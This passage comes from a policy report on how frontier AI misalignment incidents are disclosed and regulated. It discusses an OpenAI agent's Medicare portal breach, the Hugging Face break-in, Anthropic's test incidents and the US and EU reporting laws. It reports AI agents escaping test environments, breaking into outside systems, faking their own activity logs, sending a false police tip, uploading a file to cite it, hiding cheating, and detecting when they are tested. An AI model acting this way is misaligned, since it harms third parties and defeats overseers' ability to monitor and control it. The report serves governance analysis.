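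The agency's staff treated the flaw as an ordinary bug. They confirmed it, rated it as minor and began fixing it. Nobody told Australia's new AI Safety Institute. On 19 September, someone from Gallagher's office asked whether the agency had involved the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's head of cybersecurity, replied that it had not, because his team had concentrated on the incident as a cybersecurity matter. The minister's representative suggested telling the institute on Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

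The Australian government also made mistakes. Its security agencies had failed to detect the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day, and that Gallagher admitted the agency could manage it better. The news then took another eight days to reach the prime minister's office. A briefing for the minister described the breach as having no regulatory implications, but the government was soon reviewing whether OpenAI had broken the law.

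Messages show that officials also worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. On 18 September McDonald wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to make the breach public unless both sides agreed. The agency had already taken the portal offline by then, which weakened one good reason for a short silence, namely to fix the flaw before other attackers hear of it. The public remained unaware of the breach for six days after McDonald's message.

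The damage was small. Marles described the information as "not particularly sensitive" and noted that it had since become public. If the agent had altered payments or copied patients' records, OpenAI's review and the agency's handling of its inbox would have been no faster, and the delays would have mattered far more.

### OpenAI writes its own reporting rules

When OpenAI emailed Services Australia, it was already under pressure over another incident it had not disclosed. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective revealed that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers. The site had seen only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the posts and decided not to disclose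 them.

OpenAI responded that the 17,000 unwanted wiki posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had reported before. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts this distinction as real, because the Hugging Face break-in harmed a third party, while the wiki posts looked to the company like a research finding. The wiki's owners might have classified the posts differently.

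OpenAI also argued that neither it nor anyone else had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, its term for models that act against their intended goals, instructions or safety limits. That is only partly true, because OpenAI already had some guidance to draw on. The Next Web points out that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. These documents may not have been written for incidents like the flooded wiki.

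On 16 September OpenAI published its new rules in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag an incident, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to make it public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. It set no fixed timetable for complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify a third party.

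According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the slowest reporting track. So the company has set itself deadlines for mild cases but none for the cases outsiders most need to hear about. This is partly reasonable, because break-ins take longer to investigate and early publication can help other attackers. OpenAI also intends to publish a first notice "as soon as possible" when an incident affects a third party. But victims don't need a finished investigation before they can act. With a two-sentence warning, Services Australia could have closed its portal a month earlier.

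OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, a model that couldn't find a source uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it. In another, an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's orders and hide cheating. OpenAI presented the six as behaviour from the previous six months, although the file upload dates from October 2025, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports. The Medicare breach wasn't among them. By then, OpenAI had known about the breach for at least five weeks and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier.

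OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six reports as evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. The company added that the reports were not a full list of known cases and did not reflect the full range of severity. A regulator can therefore learn from them what kinds of things go wrong, but not whether these problems are becoming more common. If OpenAI publishes twice as many reports next year, its models may be behaving worse or its staff may be looking harder for problems.

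### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to examine its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which its Claude models had got into the real systems of outside organisations during tests. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), and it urged other companies to do the same. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, CyberScoop reports.

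Anthropic then widened the search beyond hacking tests, and on 9 October it published a second set of cases. Claude models had run commands on a university's server, submitted real forms to government websites and obtained public data without paying the fee. Anthropic called the impact minimal. It told the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It left most of the organisations unnamed, which served their interests as well as its own. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that they had asked for this to protect their systems.

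The Philadelphia police were one of the named victims. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent them an invented tip about an unsolved murder while practising on randomly chosen web pages. The police system marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. According to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 8 October, once it had finished a technical review. The police called the delay unacceptable.

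| Event | Time until the company found it | Further time until it told the victim | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, 11–13 July | 7 to 9 days | Same day | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Medicare breach, 18 June | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | The prime minister |
| False police tip, 18 July | 72 days | 10 days | Anthropic and the police |

The police heard about the tip 82 days after Claude sent it, almost as long as Services Australia waited for its email. Anthropic took most of that time to find the problem, then passed the news on faster than OpenAI had. But like OpenAI, it completed a review before contacting the victim. It happened to tell the police two days after Kwon testified in Sydney that waiting for the full facts was a mistake. Three cases are too few to rank the companies, especially since an invented tip is much easier to investigate than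 a break-in.

### How much was voluntary

The companies deserve some credit. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. Without the two companies' reviews, Services Australia and two of Anthropic's three victims might never have learned that anyone had been in their systems. By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations and was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records with its own models. CAISI could not have done the job on its small budget.

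Governments that want companies to search their records and report what they find have to be careful about how they respond to those reports. Albanese announced that an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. That may well be right, but a company that had never checked its records would have found nothing to apologise for. Other companies will learn not to search if those that search hardest face the worst consequences.

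However, Hugging Face, an outside company with good security, in effect started much of what later looked like voluntary openness. It published its account before OpenAI made the connection, and the reviews that uncovered the Medicare breach and Anthropic's first three cases both followed that affair. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after outsiders had exposed it, and NDTV reports that the same happened with an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

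The pressure to disclose spread to other companies. In July, KQED could name only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models. By mid-September, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had also reported incidents, months after they happened. This is a little like the chain of disclosures that Grossman and Milgrom predicted, but a developer that has still reported nothing may not have looked for incidents.

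A company can miss incidents even when it looks for them. Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 test runs, or one in every 47,000. That is more useful than OpenAI's six reports because it includes the number of runs as well as the number of failures. But in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, in a batch of records that its first search had overlooked. According to SecurityWeek, its staff found the batch in August while preparing material for METR, which was investigating the incidents.

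## What must companies disclose by law, and what escapes?

OpenAI and Anthropic largely decided for themselves when to tell outsiders about their models' break-ins, although a California law had required frontier developers to report some incidents since January 2026. New York, Illinois and the European Union have similar laws. All four laws rely heavily on disclosure duties and miss much of what happens inside the companies.

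### Asking for evidence before writing rules

California first considered a stricter law. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required frontier companies to hire outside auditors every year, keep a way to shut down their models, and assess whether those models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were hypothetical, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, warning in a message quoted by KQED that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

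Newsom then turned to a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) outlined an approach called "trust but verify". SB 53 followed that September. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, describes the problem behind the law as an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a legislature acting now may entrench rules that don't work, but if it waits for better evidence, people may get hurt. SB 53 is an attempt to act early while gathering that evidence. Companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, public bodies check the companies' claims, and later laws can build on the results.

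If a legislature in 2024 had required companies to run one particular hacking test, the test might have become so easy within two years that it no longer distinguished dangerous models from harmless ones, but companies would still have had to run it. If the legislature had instead required companies to publish whatever tests they used, it could have watched the tests improve and picked one later. A disclosure duty is also fairly easy to correct, which is what Collingridge wanted from early decisions about a technology.

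The plan works only if someone who can check the evidence receives it before the harm occurs. SB 53 does more to support trust than verification. It leaves out the audits that were in SB 1047, and Kwon and Casper found that it gives the state no independent way to test the information it receives. Few people are able to do this checking. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, though another writer has joined the California agency that receives the companies' filings.

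### What each law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) treats a company as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that will take more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

When any frontier developer releases a new model, it must publish basic facts such as the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and explain any material change within 30 days.

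This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

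Under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so promises that used to be voluntary now have legal force. But the company still chooses the wording, and it is harder to prove in court that a company broke a vague promise, so the law gives companies some reason to promise less precisely than before. Many frameworks were already vague when Stelling and colleagues graded them.

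New York's RAISE Act repeats much of SB 53, with a shorter deadline and a register of developers. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Frontier developers, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers with models made or used in New York | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties generally above 10^25 operations |
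| What the public gets | Safety framework and a report on each released model | Much the same | Summary of the training data |
| What the authority gets | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a registration statement every two years | Technical documents on request; incident reports; under the code, a safety framework and detailed model reports |
| Authority | Office of Emergency Services; only the Attorney General can sue for penalties | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office |
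| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

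Illinois has also followed California's example. Its law, SB 315, defines a reportable incident in exactly the same way, so any weakness in California's definition also affects Illinois and New York.

For a company with $100 billion in revenue, a 3 percent penalty is $3 billion, which is 3,000 times the $1 million maximum that California can fine for one violation. Smaller frontier developers in California must report incidents just as large ones must, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

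The EU AI Act covers more companies, and requires them to disclose more to the regulator than to the public. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including details of how it developed the model, and give it to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address severe risks, which Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Following the voluntary code of practice is one way for companies to show that they comply.

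The EU has already amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027, or August 2028 if the system is built into a regulated product. The AI Office's powers over model providers still began on schedule.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler adds that the documents were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests.

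In one set of requests, according to Mondaq, the Commission asked companies how they protect their models, whether independent outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor them after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to the companies that had not published training-data summaries. These companies had also stayed out of the informal talks the Office held with providers before it could impose fines.

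A request must set a deadline and warn the company of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how a company must give access to its model and how the Commission chooses independent experts to help.

The EU has the strongest legal powers of the four, at least on paper, but only modest capacity to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That may be enough to read the answers to a first round of questions, but it is a small team for examining every frontier model that reaches the European market.

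### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, and it recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's parameters without permission, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
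4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which rules out the first and third kinds. The harm fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which rules out the second. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but SB 53 doesn't require a company to report a loss of control if nobody gets hurt and the fourth kind doesn't apply.

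In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine each condition of the fourth kind and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

The first requirement is that the agents deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell whether this had happened. The agents had cheated on a test, but perhaps they had used every means available without trying to hide it. The evidence of deception became much stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their account. According to Mission Local's summary of the findings, agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

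The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to bring it out. This exclusion is narrower than KQED reported when it said the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, not to see whether the agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply.

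The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities slightly raises the potential for catastrophe, and that a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass casualties. One could argue the opposite, because two of the law's three listed causes of catastrophe are an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from control, and both happened at Hugging Face on a small scale. SB 53 doesn't specify how much of an increase is "material", or what to compare it with.

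The state took the narrower view. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators published their evidence about the faked logs. A spokesperson for the office has also told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

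That reading of the words is reasonable, but it works against the law's purpose. The legislature wanted evidence before a disaster, yet three of the four definitions apply only after someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has begun. As Arnold and Llerena note, a government hardly needs a report to learn about a disaster on that scale. Under the fourth definition, a company must work out whether its model was deceptive and how much more dangerous the world now is before it knows whether it has to file a report, even though the report is meant to help officials answer those same questions.

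Even if the incident had qualified, OpenAI and the state could have disagreed about the deadline. A developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it. If OpenAI discovered this one when its monitoring tool raised the alarm on 27 June, the report would have been due on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. If it discovered the incident on 20 July, when its investigators connected the intrusion with its own models, it would have had until 4 August, two weeks after it told the public.

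The report could have been very short, since SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July contained more than that. Arnold and Llerena would also want to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether similar incidents had come before. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May, but SB 53 would not have required the company to mention them in its report.

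### Would another law have caught it?

New York's faster 72-hour deadline would not have helped, because it applies only to incidents that a company has to report. SB 1047, which was vetoed, might have helped. Wiener told Mission Local he believes it would have covered the break-in, since it had several ways to trigger a report, but he wrote the bill and has an interest in saying so.

The EU's code of practice comes closer. Kwon and Casper note that signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches at any point in a model's life, even if they never release the model. Signatories have five days to report such a breach after learning that their model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 20 July, it had until 25 July to report, and it published its announcement on 21 July. So even if OpenAI had met every deadline in the code, the EU could have learned of the break-in from a blog post,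 as Brando Benifei complained it did.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report an event on how much officials or the public would learn from it. A company would report events that were unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or exposed a failure of its safeguards. If a full report would distract staff from stopping an attack, the company could send a short notice first and the details later. They would also let an agency adjust the definition of a reportable event by regulation, because events that are surprising now may be routine in a year.

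A broader duty would produce more reports, and Wagner's work on information capture suggests that too many can overwhelm an agency. But there are few frontier developers. If five companies each sent an office a hundred short reports a year, it would have about ten to read each week, which two or three competent people could manage. Finding people who can tell which reports matter would be harder.

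### The attorney general's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't need SB 53 to act against OpenAI. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he announced an investigation in September and sued the company in San Francisco on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, neither of which depends on how SB 53 defines an incident.

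The state alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment it failed to secure or monitor properly. It also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies while assuring customers and the public that it strictly controlled its experiments. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. No court has tested either account.

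Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The civil penalty is only $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. OpenAI is likely to worry more about having to change its practices and give up profits.

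The complaint says that OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office, during the investigation, that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the company had made 27 such incidents public by the day of the lawsuit. If the two counts use the same definition, the public knew of at most a third of them. An agent that reached the internet and did nothing harmful there could also count as an incident, so the figure doesn't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

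The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. An agent allegedly got out of its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes but didn't stop the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. Regulators would want to know about such a failure, but SB 53 probably wouldn't require anyone to report it, because no one was hurt and being slow to stop a run isn't deception by a model.

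Litigation may also show when OpenAI knew what it knew and whether it responded properly, questions that the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had agreed not to examine. Both are central to the state's case, and a court can order the company to hand over documents and make its employees testify. Other states have also made demands of OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter in which a group of attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the incident and to stop the tests that led to it until the company could show they were safe.

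But lawsuits are a slow and uncertain way to learn about AI. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, though the company says it has dealt with the state constructively. A company facing penalties has an incentive to disclose as little as the law allows, and if the two sides settle, much of the evidence may never reach a courtroom. A lawsuit also starts only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, Bonta might have had nothing to investigate.

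### What the laws miss inside the companies

The Hugging Face case involved an internal model, and Kwon and Casper's study of the laws, written six months earlier, focuses on such models. They found that legislators had mostly borrowed their rules from product law, in which a company develops a product, finishes it, and then sells it. An internal model may never be finished or sold.

It is often unclear whether the rules apply to an internal model. In California and New York, developers must publish a report on a model when they make it available to outsiders. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research prototype that took part in the break-in, so it would never have had to publish a report on it. Both states also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how many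 employees use the model, how many hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. New York's law also covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

The EU's position is more favourable to regulators. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act covers most internal models, even though model providers' duties begin when a company places a model on the market. One of the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, says that a model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use. A company that uses a model for real work normally connects it to tools and data, making it part of such a system. The Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research, but Kwon and Casper doubt that this protects a company using AI to speed up the development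 of its next product. They also say that the boundaries remain untested.

California and New York ask for a summary of internal risks every three months, though California lets a company propose another reasonable schedule. Internal models can change much faster. Staff may train a model further on the company's own code, give it new tools, connect it to other models or split it into several versions, without the fixed release dates that customers expect.

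The laws partly rely on companies to notice important changes between reports, but the companies decide which changes are important. Suppose a company promises a new risk assessment whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by at least 10 points. Ten updates of 4 points each would raise the score by 40 without triggering an assessment if the company compares each version only with the previous one. The EU's code also leaves this judgment to the company, which must do a new assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think that a change has materially undermined its earlier case for safety.

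Regulators also receive summaries instead of evidence. A summary might say that a model "rarely" tried to escape during testing. An official can't tell whether that means 2 attempts in 10,000 runs or 2 in 50, or whether the testers gave the model a realistic chance to escape. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from a company's internal use of its models, so a company that does fewer assessments has less to report. The company's safety framework should limit this, because the framework must explain how the company assesses these risks, and the company must follow it. But Arnold and Llerena warn that requiring reports without setting minimum standards for the assessments encourages companies to skip them or do them badly.

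The EU asks for much more detail, but mainly about models on the market. Signatories of the code must give the AI Office detailed reports on those models, including test results. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the Office to receive little beyond the general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. The Office could demand more, but it would need to know what to ask for.

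California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has an online portal for incident reports and internal risk summaries, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. But at the August hearing, seven months after SB 53 took effect, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

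Requiring companies to report every experiment would be a mistake, because engineers at a frontier developer constantly try out new versions of a model, and a regulator would learn nothing from most of these trials. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that drawing the line between what must be reported and what need not be in the wrong place would burden ordinary research. They also explain that the line is hard to draw because an internal model that writes code for its own successor is both doing useful work and serving as an experiment.

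### Cost, duplication and the advantage of size

The industry's most common objection is cost. In August 2025, while lobbying against SB 53, OpenAI wrote to Newsom that large firms can absorb the cost of complying but young ones often can't. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a similar argument from Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Staff, technology, policies and review committees all slow development, and established companies can pay for them more easily than newcomers can. Regulation could then protect the companies already in the lead from competition.

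SB 53 exempts smaller companies from most of its duties. A start-up that builds an app on somebody else's model has no obligations under the law. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must publish about a page of basic facts and report serious incidents. Developers can put the required information in documents they would publish anyway, such as the technical report that usually accompanies a new model.

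Exempting small companies is risky because revenue is a poor guide to danger. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model before it has earned much from customers. California's legislature conceded that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers.

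The cost argument also treats two different expenses as one. A company that has already done a risk assessment can summarize it cheaply. Monitoring thousands of agents well enough to know what they did is expensive, and OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But most of that expense comes from operating dangerous models safely, and a responsible company would have to pay it even if it never had to disclose its findings.

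A better objection is that the laws duplicate one another. Once New York's law takes effect, a developer with a single serious incident could owe a report to New York within 72 hours, to California within 15 days and to Brussels within some number of days, each in a different form. The three American states do share one definition. SB 53 also overrides local rules on the same subject that California's cities and counties have adopted since the start of 2025, and the Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting rule as compliance with its own, though Congress has not provided one. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that they didn't regret opposing it, and Khanna argued that regulation belongs at the federal level. A single federal report would be simpler, but until one exists, duplication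 is a stronger reason to harmonise the state laws than to drop them.

### OpenAI changes sides

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. It said in a LinkedIn post the law should require companies to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or getting hold of confidential data. It also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

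The company had obvious reasons to say this. It needed to reassure regulators and investors, and it was already paying for safeguards that a new law would force on its rivals. Kimura thinks the proposal could both protect OpenAI's lead and be necessary for safety. That seems right, so the state has to judge the proposal by its likely effects, whatever OpenAI's motives.

A duty to monitor would close part of the information gap, because a company can't report what it never noticed. Better monitoring might have revealed the Medicare breach within hours instead of weeks. It would have helped less in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's staff got an alarm and let the test continue. Unless California also widens its four definitions, a company could find dozens of incidents in which nobody got hurt and still not have to report most of them to the state.

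## Does compulsory disclosure change what companies do?

Disclosure laws for frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects well. But governments have required other industries to publish unflattering facts about themselves for decades, and researchers have studied how the companies responded. The published figures usually improved, but it is harder to show that the air, the food or the cars improved as much.

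### Factories that had to count their pollution

In December 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which makes factories report how much of each listed chemical they release but sets no limit on the amount. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. By 1999 reported releases were about 46 percent lower than in 1988, counting only the chemicals and industries that were on the list throughout.

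Investors reacted at once. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that 436 listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the figures came out, after allowing for wider market movements. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the 40 companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is consistent with shareholder pressure, though companies with unusually bad figures may also have had the cheapest cuts still to make.

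It is much less clear how far pollution itself fell. The duty began everywhere at once, so researchers have no similar factories without it to compare. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could have reduced pollution too. Some of the reported decline comes from the reporting threshold. A factory that uses 10,100 pounds of a chemical one year may have to report its releases, but if it uses 9,900 pounds the next, it falls below the threshold and its releases are no longer counted. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts.

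*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' reports for 12 chemicals with readings from the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors didn't always show drops as large as the factories had reported. This doesn't prove that anyone lied, because monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and other sources. Some of the reported improvement was probably real, but nobody knows how much.

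### Restaurant grades and calorie counts

Los Angeles County began making restaurants post hygiene grades in their windows in early 1998, after a hidden-camera television report showed filthy kitchens. Cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, and Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used those differences to estimate its effects. Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent. Revenue rose by nearly 6 percent at restaurants with an A and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. Hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. For years people cited this as the best proof that disclosure works.

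The result on food poisoning did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) collected more data for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California just before the grades were introduced, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell in the same way in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The higher inspection scores are weak evidence too, since inspectors knew that a restaurant would now lose its A if they gave it 89 instead of 90.

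Calorie labels slightly reduce the calories people order. Bollinger, Leslie and Sorensen (2011), in *Calorie Posting in Chain Restaurants*, analysed more than 100 million Starbucks purchases. After New York City required the labels, calories per purchase fell by 6 percent there compared with Boston and Philadelphia. Starbucks customers aren't typical, however. A 2025 Cochrane review by Clarke and colleagues pooled many experiments and found an average reduction of 1.8 percent, or about 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal.

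Calorie labelling may have changed what restaurant chains did more than what their customers did. Grummon and colleagues (2021) followed the menus of large American chains from 2012 to 2019. Existing dishes had about as many calories after national labelling began as before, but newly introduced dishes had about 25 percent fewer than those introduced earlier. Every large chain had to comply, so the study had no unlabelled chains for comparison, and a general fashion for lighter food could also explain the drop. Still, a company may well change a product because it expects people to read the label, even if few of them do.

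### How Volkswagen passed its tests

Before selling a diesel car in the United States, a manufacturer has to show that it meets limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The car is tested on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen installed software that detected this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

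The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars with measuring equipment on board. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens passed in California's state laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a repair that didn't fix them. It admitted using software to cheat the tests only in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

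Volkswagen had filed every figure the law required, in the same form as its competitors, and faced heavy penalties for lying. The system failed for six years because regulators tested the cars under conditions the company could predict. Someone must also be willing and able to act on the measurements. In Europe, the Commission's research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, but national authorities did not look for cheating software.

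The engineers who tested the cars could at least get hold of them, but nobody outside the company can borrow an AI model that is used only internally. Some frontier models can also tell when they are being tested, so a developer could file a misleading result without knowing it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write their software on purpose.

### When disclosure works, and for whom

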